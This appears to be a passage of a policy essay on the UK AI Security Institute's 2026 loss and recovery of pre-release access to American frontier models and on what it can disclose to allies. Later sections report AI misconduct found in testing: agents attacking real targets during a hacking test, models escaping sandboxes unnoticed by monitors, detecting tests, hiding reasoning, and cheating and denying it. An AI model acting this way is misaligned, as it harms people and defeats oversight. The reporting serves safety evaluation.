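The main omission from all three agreements is the developer. The governments have agreed to exchange information about frontier models, but much of it comes from American companies that are not parties to the agreements. AISI told the Australians it would share what it knows about frontier capabilities, but it learns many of the details on terms negotiated with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. If those terms forbid passing the details on, AISI can share its methods and general conclusions but little else. Each new partnership might also make a developer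 slightly more careful about what it tells AISI, because it cannot easily tell who else will receive the information.

The announcements also don't cover what happens if a supplier state tells its companies to stop cooperating. This happened to AISI in September 2026, and the 2024 memorandum contained no provision it could invoke in response.

### June: the American government goes first

The episode began on 2 June 2026, when the White House published an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Under the order, as RUSI describes it, the US government previews the most capable models before any other "trusted partner". Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) puts the testing period at 30 days before release, and adds that some technology companies reportedly lobbied against an earlier version that allowed longer.

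The preview is voluntary, and *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the order includes a promise that the process will not become a de facto "licensing regime". For a foreign tester, though, who got access first mattered more than whether the preview was compulsory. If American agencies have a model to themselves for the last 30 days before release, a British team can test it in advance only if the developer finishes the model earlier or delays the launch. Before the order, AISI could negotiate its own slot with each company. It had received Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April and published an evaluation of how the model performed in simulated cyberattacks.

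The government used compulsion ten days later, on 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the export control directive against foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, the version for general use, only three days earlier. RUSI reports that the justification combined the importance of "emerging and foundational technologies" to national security with a dispute over a jailbreak (a way of talking the model out of its safety rules) that adversaries might exploit. The directive covered "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States. On its face, that included the staff of AISI, which had tested the previous model for Anthropic two months before.

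The government eased its restrictions on 26 June. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a Commerce Department letter that let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners". The department later lifted the remaining restrictions.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI was under pressure. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that OpenAI planned a limited rollout of its next model at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was not the company's "preferred long term model". OpenAI executives also pointed out that the voluntary framework in the order did not exist yet. For several weeks, developers were therefore asking permission without a written procedure. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin,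 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use the new models.

Officials met technology leaders on 4 August to settle the review process. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the review would cover only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. A foreign safety body most needs the developer's help with these models, because anyone can download an open one.

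### September: AISI drops out

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, limiting access to a set of American organisations. It said it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". AISI was not among the testers. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) noted fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

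The British government's public response was mild. The Cabinet Office said AISI continued to "collaborate closely" with its industry partners, including Anthropic. It could also cite a case from the same week, when AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model, which OpenAI rated "critical" for its hacking ability.

The explanation came out on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked for the US to test new models first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that on 22 September Anthropic had already launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump and Prime Minister Burnham met at the United Nations that day. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September, according to Stan, and Henry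 de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

The American official who spoke to Politico gave two reasons: the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies". The first is a sensible argument for a short delay. If a model can find new flaws in American government software, the government will want to fix them before anyone else, even an ally, runs the model. The second reason is a claim to priority and would justify a delay of any length. The president's language was closer to this second reason. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, says he remarked that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

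The official also said that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished testing it. If they had, the policy really was about the order of testing, and Mythos 5.1 reached London late because the American review was slow. Otherwise, officials were applying the policy selectively. Neither government has published anything that shows which explanation is correct.

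### What AISI lost in the meantime

AISI lost access to the version of the model most relevant to its work, though the damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.1, which was on general sale, blocks many requests about biology and hacking, while Mythos 5.1 is more permissive. AISI could presumably still study Fable 5.1, including how well its filters worked, but without Mythos 5.1 it could not easily measure what the model could do for someone who got past them.

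METR, an American non-profit based in Berkeley, did get access to Mythos 5.1. It had ten business days with the model and could see its reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR was assessing whether the model could speed up AI research, so its work did not replace AISI's work on weapons and cyberattacks. Its unpaid agreement let Anthropic review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR has no government vetting or state backing, yet it could test a model that AISI could not, which suggests that nationality mattered more than security or competence.

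AISI also lost time, which matters because its findings are most useful before a launch. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, recounts that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed all of them before release. A developer can still fix a flaw reported a month after launch, but the public will have had access to the flawed model for that month.

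Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until Washington restored access, from Politico's report to the Telegraph's on 11 October. The gap was 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. At least four models came out in that period without the usual British test or with the test in doubt.

### October: the reversal

The Telegraph credited the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the companies whose unreleased models AISI could see again. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, near AISI's offices, but was subject to Washington's decision because it belongs to an American company.

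Reports of the reversal give few details. Butcher, Kommersant and The Straits Times all relay the Telegraph's account, and none mentions conditions or a timetable. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri treated the restoration as a fact five weeks later, so it is fairly safe to believe that access came back, though it is less clear what kind of access it was.

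### Dependence or appreciation

A pessimist would conclude that AISI depends on American favour. It has no legal powers and no frontier developer at home, so a request was enough to shut it out. The companies reportedly raised no objection. AISI regained access because a minister lobbied for it, and could not have insisted on it. RUSI had warned in June that the government can also command what companies offer voluntarily. If this reading is right, AISI could lose access in the next dispute over trade or regulation even if its work is flawless.

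Stronger legal powers would not necessarily help. If Parliament let AISI demand models, an American company might face a British law requiring disclosure and an American directive forbidding it. The company would probably obey the American government, which could shut it down. Powers to compel are therefore much more useful against a reluctant company than against a determined supplier state. A domestic developer would make more difference, because AISI would always have a model to test and Britain would have something to trade. RUSI notes that a coalition including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". That model would need to be nearly as capable as the American ones to give AISI much independence, which seems a long way off.

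The White House changed its mind quickly although no treaty obliged it to, which could be grounds for optimism. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust" and rested on Britain's place in the Five Eyes. The American government gets free work from some of the best testers in the world, and the developers get a list of flaws to fix. Giving that up to make a point about sovereignty would do the US more harm than good, and officials in Washington may have recognised this.

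But the quick reversal is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because American policy was shifting for other reasons at the same time and AISI may simply have benefited. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters took the reversal as a sign of a softer stance on international AI safety in general.

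The two readings are partly compatible, since Washington can value AISI's work and still be free to interrupt it. But they lead to different predictions about the next dispute, and some facts would help decide between them.

- **What Narayan said or offered.** If American testers had told the White House that they missed the British findings, the optimist is right. If Britain gave ground on its digital services tax or its online safety rules, it bought the access back, and could have to pay again.
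- **Who tests first now.** The September request was only that the US should go first. If AISI now receives models at the same time as CAISI, the White House really has backed down. If it receives them after CAISI has finished, the White House has what it asked for, and the "reversal" is mostly a faster version of the same policy.
- **Whether others got in too.** Similar access for the Canadian or Japanese institutes would suggest a general softening. An exception for AISI alone would suggest that its work, or its intelligence ties, had earned it.
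- **Whether access survives disagreement.** Narayan was due to say on 12 October that frontier laboratories could not be left to regulate themselves, and Burnham has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safety standards. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. If AISI keeps its early access while its own government campaigns against American policy, that would be the best evidence that Washington wants the testing for its own sake.

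The pessimist's account of AISI's position fits the evidence so far better, because the United States showed that it could cut off access with a request, and it still can. The optimist may well be right about why access resumed. A foreign government that deals with AISI should therefore expect access to American models to be good most of the time, but should not sign any agreement that would fail if access stopped for six weeks.

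### The honest broker

Some of AISI's supporters want it to be more than a junior partner to Washington. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it is "uniquely placed" to be an honest broker, especially on highly technical subjects, because of its talent and because neither AI superpower created it. Taylor describes it as keeping Britain in touch with both the US and China. Bradley could imagine AISI warning China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

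A body can come from neither superpower and still not be neutral between them. Bradley attributes the strength of the American partnership to the Five Eyes, an alliance that spies on China. A Chinese official would reasonably assume that anything China's institutes told AISI could reach Washington. AISI can't easily fix this by moving closer to Beijing. American officials justified the June directive partly by the risk that adversaries would exploit a flaw in the models, and they would probably be warier of a tester with close ties to China. Anything AISI did to become a more credible broker in China would therefore tend to make it less welcome as a custodian in the US, and without American models it would have nothing worth brokering.

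Bradley's example would need less trust than a negotiation because AISI would only be passing on a message, but a warning about a biological weapon is still hard to send. If AISI describes the dangerous capability in detail, the message may help somebody who wants the weapon. If it leaves the detail out, the Chinese side has to trust the word of an institution inside a rival's intelligence alliance.

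AISI could get around this problem by starting with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models. If AISI found a dangerous capability in a Qwen model, it could tell Chinese researchers which test it had used, and they could repeat the test on their own copy. AISI could do this without a developer's permission and without revealing American secrets. The exchange would resolve little between the two governments, but it would let each side find out whether the other answers honestly when honesty carries little risk.

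AISI would also compete with direct talks between the US and China. Chatham House reports that Trump and Xi said at their May 2026 summit in Beijing that they would reopen an official dialogue on AI safety that had been on hold since 2024. While that channel works, neither side needs the UK to carry messages. Chatham House suggests Switzerland, Singapore and the UK as hosts for policy backchannels in case the official talks stall during a crisis. Hosting talks is a smaller job than vouching for one superpower to the other, and it suits a middle power better. The host needs discretion and a reputation for fairness, and neither superpower has to show it a model.

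### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht doubts that countries like Britain can influence frontier AI at all. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, an essay addressed to AI safety advocates, he argues that they have wasted effort trying to use middle powers to influence American and Chinese developers.

Leicht argues that domestic law gives middle powers little leverage, because a developer that finds a European rule too annoying can enlist the American government against it. Treaties give them even less, since the United Nations has no real power over an issue when a major power objects. Both approaches worked best while AI was an obscure subject that mid-level officials could settle quietly. Now presidents and voters are paying attention, and Leicht doesn't believe an American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. He thinks trying anyway does harm, because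 it lets opponents in the US dismiss AI safety as a European import. He would rather see middle powers prepare for the consequences of AI at home, by building defences against misuse and protecting their economies.

AISI's experience in 2026 closely fits the point about obscurity. Its access grew out of quiet arrangements between technical staff and companies, and the trouble started when the White House took an interest in who saw new models. This experience also supports Leicht's view that goodwill towards allies does little to constrain Washington.

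But Leicht is criticizing pressure on developers, which AISI has mostly avoided. AISI, a British government body, helped OpenAI repair more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 before its release, and OpenAI welcomed the help. Leicht's claim that middle powers will never influence AI development is too strong if it covers cases like this one. He could fairly reply that such influence lasts only while it suits the developer and its government. A tester that asks a company to fix a filter is useful, but one that asks it to delay a profitable launch by six months is a nuisance and could expect the treatment Leicht predicts.

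This narrows the claim about honest brokers. AISI might help the superpowers understand a danger both already want to avoid, but it has little prospect of persuading either to accept an unwelcome limit. Leicht does allow that middle powers might affect development again if they first become strong in their own right. For AISI, that would mean having something the US could not easily get elsewhere, so the quality of its testing and the question of a domestic developer matter here too.

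### Brokers in Asia

Other middle powers may be better placed than Britain to mediate between Washington and Beijing. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) compares South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", countries with real technical capacity and enough flexibility to deal with both sides.

Tran's theory starts from the fact that nobody fully understands how large AI models reach their answers. Techniques for explaining a model mostly produce plausible stories after the fact, and different techniques can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Commercial and military competition also discourages developers from disclosing much. Regulators therefore fall back on procedures such as audits, certificates and disclosure rules. Tran compares this with drug regulation, which relies on clinical trials and later monitoring even when nobody knows exactly how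 a drug works. Authority then shifts from people who can explain the model to people who run a trusted procedure. When the great powers can't credibly check each other's AI, a capable country with ties to both may be able to certify, translate and mediate.

The study identifies three ways swing states use this position. They delay commitments and hedge to keep access to both technological systems. They align selectively, siding with one power on some matters without joining its bloc. And they act as intermediaries on norms, helping countries with different rules find terms they can all accept.

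Singapore seems the most promising of the three. Its safety institute leads joint tests in the international network, which includes the US, while its national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, according to RUSI. It therefore has working knowledge of both American and Chinese technology. South Korea hosted the summit that produced the network, but its military alliance with the US gives it a milder form of Britain's problem with Beijing. India was not among the network's first members and has a tense border with China. None of their institutes began with a budget or staff close to AISI's, so for now they could host or translate more easily than certify an advanced model.

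Hedging helps a country stay on speaking terms with both superpowers, but it also makes it harder for that country to act as a custodian of another state's technology. A supplier state wants a plain promise about who will see the model, and a country that keeps its commitments vague on purpose can't easily give one. Singapore's hedging might make it a better place than London for American and Chinese officials to discuss an accident, but a worse place to keep American model weights.

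Tran's account better explains how a country could gain authority in judging models than how it could reassure one government about another. An audit can show that a model refuses dangerous requests, but not whether a ministry has kept a copy of the weights or given the findings to its armed forces. Much of the distrust between governments is about such conduct. To address that distrust, a broker would need evidence about what people in the other country were doing, which neither superpower has offered to Singapore, Seoul, Delhi or London.

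## What an institute can show a partner

AISI can decide how much of its own work to show other governments, but it cannot make them disclose anything. Transparency towards a partner means giving that government enough information to judge the institute's findings and conduct, under an agreement about who else may see it. Publication makes the information available to everyone, including attackers, without any such agreement.

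Publication exposes mistakes better than confidential sharing does. When AISI publishes a method, academics, developers and other institutes can all look for errors, and some of them would want to find one. A confidential report to the Canadian government can contain far more detail, but only a few cleared officials will read it, and they may not want to embarrass a partner. For its first two years, AISI mostly kept its results confidential. In December 2025, it wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had so far shared them primarily within government and with AI companies.

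An institute that is open with allies may not be open at home. In a September 2026 letter on the UK Parliament's website, a committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer its meeting request and had then offered a date when members would be away.

### A scale of disclosure

An institute can show a partner seven kinds of thing, listed here roughly in order of how much the partner can check for itself.

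| What the institute shows | What the partner learns | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate and staffing | Whom the institute answers to, and whether it has the people for the job | Very little |
| Test methods and code | How the institute tests, and whether the tests are any good | Developers may train models to pass |
| Aggregate results | How fast abilities and safeguards are changing | Little, unless a trend points to one model |
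| Results for a named model | Whether this model is a worry | The developer's goodwill; a hint to attackers about where to look |
| Raw transcripts and vulnerabilities | The evidence itself, which the partner can interpret differently | Working attacks and dangerous instructions |
| Joint testing | How the institute gets its results, and whether others get the same ones | Private test questions; each side's weaknesses as a tester |
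| Inspection of the institute's own security | How it looks after what it holds | A map of its defences |

Safety bodies mostly release information about models, which is what a receiving state wants. A supplier state deciding whether to let a model go abroad has more use for information about the custodian, but safety bodies release much less of that.

Even an institute's mandate and staff list can matter. AISI's website named Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, as interim director, a post he still held in late 2025. His background might reassure an American official, because the US already trusts GCHQ with secrets, but a Chinese official would probably take it as confirmation that AISI and British intelligence are close.

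### Methods and code

AISI has been most open about its tools. In April 2024 it released Inspect, the software it uses to test language models, for anyone to download and modify. An Inspect test has three main parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a "solver" that takes the model through them (with tools or several turns if needed), and a "scorer" that grades the output, sometimes using a second model. AISI added dozens of ready-made tests that November. Its blog also lists a toolkit for confining AI agents during tests, released in August 2025, and parts of its wider research software, released in June 2026.

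A partner with Inspect can read how AISI scores an answer and rerun a published test on any model it can access. But it can't tell from the code which settings AISI used on an unreleased model, and settings greatly affect the results. Testers usually cap the computing power an AI agent may use on a task. AISI found that raising the cap changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and how fast frontier AI appears to improve. Two honest institutes using different caps could therefore report different abilities for the same model. To be useful, a disclosure of method should include the computing cap, the number of attempts, and whether the developer had switched off the model's safeguards.

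AISI has published the tools for running its tests and some of the tests themselves, but it keeps the most sensitive question sets private so that they still work as tests. That seems right, but it means the results partners care about most are the hardest for them to check.

### From trends to a named model

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on the institute's first two years of testing in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, called it the most robust public evidence from a government body so far, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

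An institute can usefully show a partner trends, such as how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. A receiving state can use this lag to estimate when a restricted ability will be available to anyone with enough computers. If a freely downloadable model will match a closed one in about half a year, guarding the closed model's weights keeps its abilities restricted for about that long, at least for the abilities that AISI measured.

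Results for a named model are more informative but need the developer's cooperation. In late September 2026, while the White House's request about AISI was still in force, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target relies on. Before Astra's release, AISI gave it hacking exercises in a scenario simulated entirely by other language models, so nothing it did could affect a real computer. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off, which let AISI see what the model would attempt without them. Astra went beyond its task to attack forbidden targets more often than the earlier OpenAI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

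A foreign government could act on these findings, for example by keeping Astra off sensitive networks. It would also need to consider that the customers' version has its filters on, unlike the version tested, so the result measures the model's tendencies more than the risk to an ordinary user. AISI published a testing report alongside the findings, which a partner's specialists can challenge.

### The letter to the prime minister

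AISI's most prominent disclosure of 2026 was a four-page letter that contained more judgement than results. De Zoete and Burnikell dated it 29 November, and the prime minister's office published it the next day, after Burnham had read two passages aloud to a parliamentary committee. In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne posted, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors say companies are using AI to build their next models and there is evidence that this is speeding up development. They believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it.

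*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) also quotes the directors as writing that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their statement that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

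An ally can learn from these passages what AISI has concluded and how sure it is. The stated uncertainty helps because a partner making plans needs to know whether AISI thinks something is likely or merely possible. But no one can work out from the passages how AISI got from its tests to its conclusion. Some of the evidence followed on 2 December, in the technical report on monitoring described below.

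The letter could also serve as limited evidence of independence, since a directorate of a ministry that promotes AI was warning about AI in public. But Burnham told the committee that he had decided in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20, so the warning suited him. A letter that undercut the prime minister's plans would be much better evidence that AISI tells ministers what they don't want to hear.

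### Testing together

Joint testing lets a partner see how an institute works as well as what it concludes. The international network has run three such exercises, mostly to improve its methods.

The November 2024 pilot used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts when it should rely on a supplied text, and its abilities in several languages.

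In February 2025 the network moved on to testing safeguards in different languages, using the open models Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports the results. Testers gave the models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to persuade the model to break its rules. Human reviewers and a language model graded the replies. Both the safeguards and the automated grader were less reliable in some languages than in others. Kenya therefore could not safely assume that a British result in English would hold for people who use the same model in Kiswahili.

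The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on hacking. The participants ran public tests on a mix of open and closed models. They focused on how to run such tests, because agents are hard to compare. An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and its score may change if a tester gives it slightly different tools.

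This makes disagreement between testers hard to interpret. If AISI and the Korean institute get different scores, one of them may have made a mistake, they may have used different settings, or the model may be inconsistent. Agreement can also mislead. Two institutes that both use Inspect share any bugs in it, so their matching scores are weaker confirmation than matching scores from separately written software.

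AISI and its American counterpart have also tested models together before release. AISI lists joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. The 2024 tests probably did more for mutual trust. Neither institute has much reason to overrate a Chinese model, but in 2024 the American testers were judging their own country's products alongside a British team that could compare results.

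### Showing its own security

AISI disclosed the most about itself after a failure. Its *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026 describes how, on 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI had given AI agents a hacking challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. It ran the challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, or about 8 per cent, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet.

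AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it and published its account a week later, with a full technical report. It paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. With help from the NCSC, it tightened internet access, monitored tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them, and by 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

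This is good evidence that AISI will keep a custodian's promise to report a loss, because it told the public when it could have told only the people affected. It is weaker evidence that AISI can keep things secure. Something did go wrong, the hour is counted from discovery rather than from the first unauthorised action, and AISI is describing its own repairs. In another self-examination that AISI published in April 2026, an AI agent confined on its research platform worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A foreign government that reads this learns that AISI looks for its own weaknesses and has found some.

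An institute that publishes its failures can look worse than one that hides them. The incident gave Washington a much better-documented reason to hesitate over AISI than either of the reasons the American official gave in September. No report of the episode suggests that the White House used this reason, and several developers had similar incidents. But a partner that punishes institutes for disclosing failures will soon be told about fewer of them.

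Inspection would go further, because the visitors would choose what to look at. American engineers might ask for the access logs of one machine on one date, or question the staff who use it. Britain has done something similar with a foreign supplier, examining Huawei's code at a dedicated centre, but it has not announced any offer to let foreigners examine AISI. It would have reason to be reluctant, because the inspectors would leave with a good idea of how to break in, and their report would also have to be kept secret.

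### Why the institute cannot show everything

Developers' confidentiality terms limit what AISI can pass on, and a developer may also control what an evaluator publishes. Byrne told Burnham at the November hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the developer removed a passage to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment. Evaluators could reduce this problem by agreeing with developers in advance on what they may remove and stating in the report whether the removals affect the conclusion.

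The Five Eyes rule requiring the originator's permission first is stricter. If AISI combines its own test results with an American intelligence report to warn Australia about a model, it needs American permission to send the warning. If the Americans refuse, AISI has to remove their material, and the Australians may receive a vaguer warning without knowing why.

Allies take this rule seriously even when the information is already largely public. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal in London ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs summarising what American intelligence had told Britain about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. An American court had already made much of the substance public. The White House protested anyway, and in 2013 Parliament passed a law that lets civil courts hear such material in closed session. Because both governments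 protect their relationship this carefully, AISI's wish to be open would carry little weight.

Test questions that would help an attacker are also hard to share. AISI can tell a partner that a model answered 70 per cent of its questions on biological weapons correctly, but the figure means little without the questions, which might cover textbook chemistry or the steps on which real weapons programmes fail. A few cleared specialists from the partner country could read the questions in a secure room and take nothing away. Alternatively, each institute could write its own set and run it on the same model. If scores on both sets are sharply higher than the previous model's, the two governments can be fairly confident that the danger has grown, even though neither has seen the other's questions.

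An institute can show even less to a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines whether working together in each area of research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. It finds that shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI are more suitable areas for cooperation. Evaluations are harder, because a good test of a dangerous ability partly describes that ability.

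On the scale above, this would let AISI show a Chinese institute how it documents a test, reports an incident or decides when to stop an experiment, but would rule out sharing most transcripts and nearly all vulnerabilities. The useful distinction is between knowledge of how to run a test well, which makes both countries safer, and knowledge of what the test found, which may help one of them attack the other. The distinction isn't clean, because better methods for drawing out a model's full hacking ability will improve a safety test and also help anyone who wants to use the model for hacking.

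### A confirmation without the evidence

Governments sometimes have to rely on an attestation because any useful disclosure would be dangerous. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cyber agency had received an American briefing and confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat.

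Outsiders had to decide how much the British confirmation added to the American claim. That depends on what the agency did after the briefing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a third country starts out 80 per cent sure that the claim is right. If British mathematicians worked through the attack themselves, they might confirm a true claim 95 per cent of the time and a false one only 5 per cent of the time. Their confirmation would then raise the third country's confidence to about 99 per cent:

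(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05) ≈ 0.99

If the British mostly relied on the Americans' word, they might confirm a false claim 80 per cent of the time, and the same calculation then puts the probability that the claim is true at only about 83 per cent. The public could not tell whether the British had relied on the Americans or checked the claim themselves. The word "valid" suggests that somebody checked the mathematics, and GCHQ, the cyber agency's parent, certainly has people who can do that. Still, a foreign ministry would probably be wrong to count the American and British statements as two independent findings.

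The motives are fairly encouraging. An intelligence service that wanted to exploit the weakness would do better to keep quiet, and the Americans were urging the most sensitive US networks to move quickly to newer "post-quantum" standards, which the companies said were unaffected. A suspicious government might still wonder whether the two allies were steering everyone towards standards they could already break, and the confirmation doesn't rule that out. The public competition that produced the newer standards is better reassurance, because cryptographers from many countries tried to break the candidates.

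A third country could therefore reasonably decide to speed up its move to the newer standards, but it could not work out which of its systems to fix first or whether anyone had already used the weakness against it. The United Kingdom may have been able to work out both after its briefing, so the episode also showed other governments what they miss by not being briefed.

The attestation worked as well as it did because most countries needed to replace their old cryptography anyway, so following the recommendation made sense even if the claim was exaggerated. An assurance that a model is safe enough for a hospital requires much more trust, because a recipient who wrongly believes it will take too few precautions.

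Attestations also leak information. The British agency implied that it had not known about the weakness before when it called it new, although a rival might suspect that it would have said so anyway. Each reassurance about what was unaffected narrowed an attacker's search slightly, as when the Financial Times reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. A body that wants to attest to a finding without disclosing it has to settle its wording before anyone asks questions, because refusing to answer a fifth question after answering four also reveals something.

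### When models recognise the test

Even if a partner received all the questions, settings and transcripts, the results could still be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. That could happen even when the developer deploys exactly the model that the institute tested, because advanced models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well because it has detected a likely test may behave differently when it detects none.

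American models were the first to recognise safety tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. The finding came from Neo Research, a laboratory that also found Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 recognising tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

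AISI's main evidence on the subject is *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December with a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another's actions, written reasoning or both. A system is "monitorable" to the extent that this can catch it doing something undesirable. While testing models before their release, AISI tracked several properties that make monitoring possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than it had expected.

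凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the main experiments.

- **Reasoning that stays off the page.** AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. The more a model can do without writing, the less a monitor can learn by reading.
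- **Leaving things out on request.** Researchers told models to omit particular content from their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.
- **Escaping unnoticed.** Models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually carried out succeeded without an alarm. Earlier models had stayed below 15 per cent.
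- **Suspecting a test.** In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it in 96 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A partner could easily misread the 45 per cent figure, even though it is accurate. It excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of all runs. Counting every run, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent (0.36 × 0.45). The version AISI tested also had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

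The 96 per cent figure also needs careful interpretation. A model that raises the possibility of a test has not necessarily concluded that it is in one, and may not act differently even if it has. But an evaluator who wants to know how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test has only the other 4 per cent of runs to study, and those may be unusual in other ways. Some models may also suspect a test without writing this down, which AISI's mathematics experiment makes more plausible.

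Models also distort scores in a simpler way, by cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks and caught all five cheating. Most of them would not admit it when asked. Cheating can inflate a model's score and make it look more dangerous than it is, while good behaviour put on for the examiners can make it look safer. A partner that receives only the final score cannot tell whether either has happened. With the transcripts it has some chance, which is a good argument for sharing them with close allies despite the risk.

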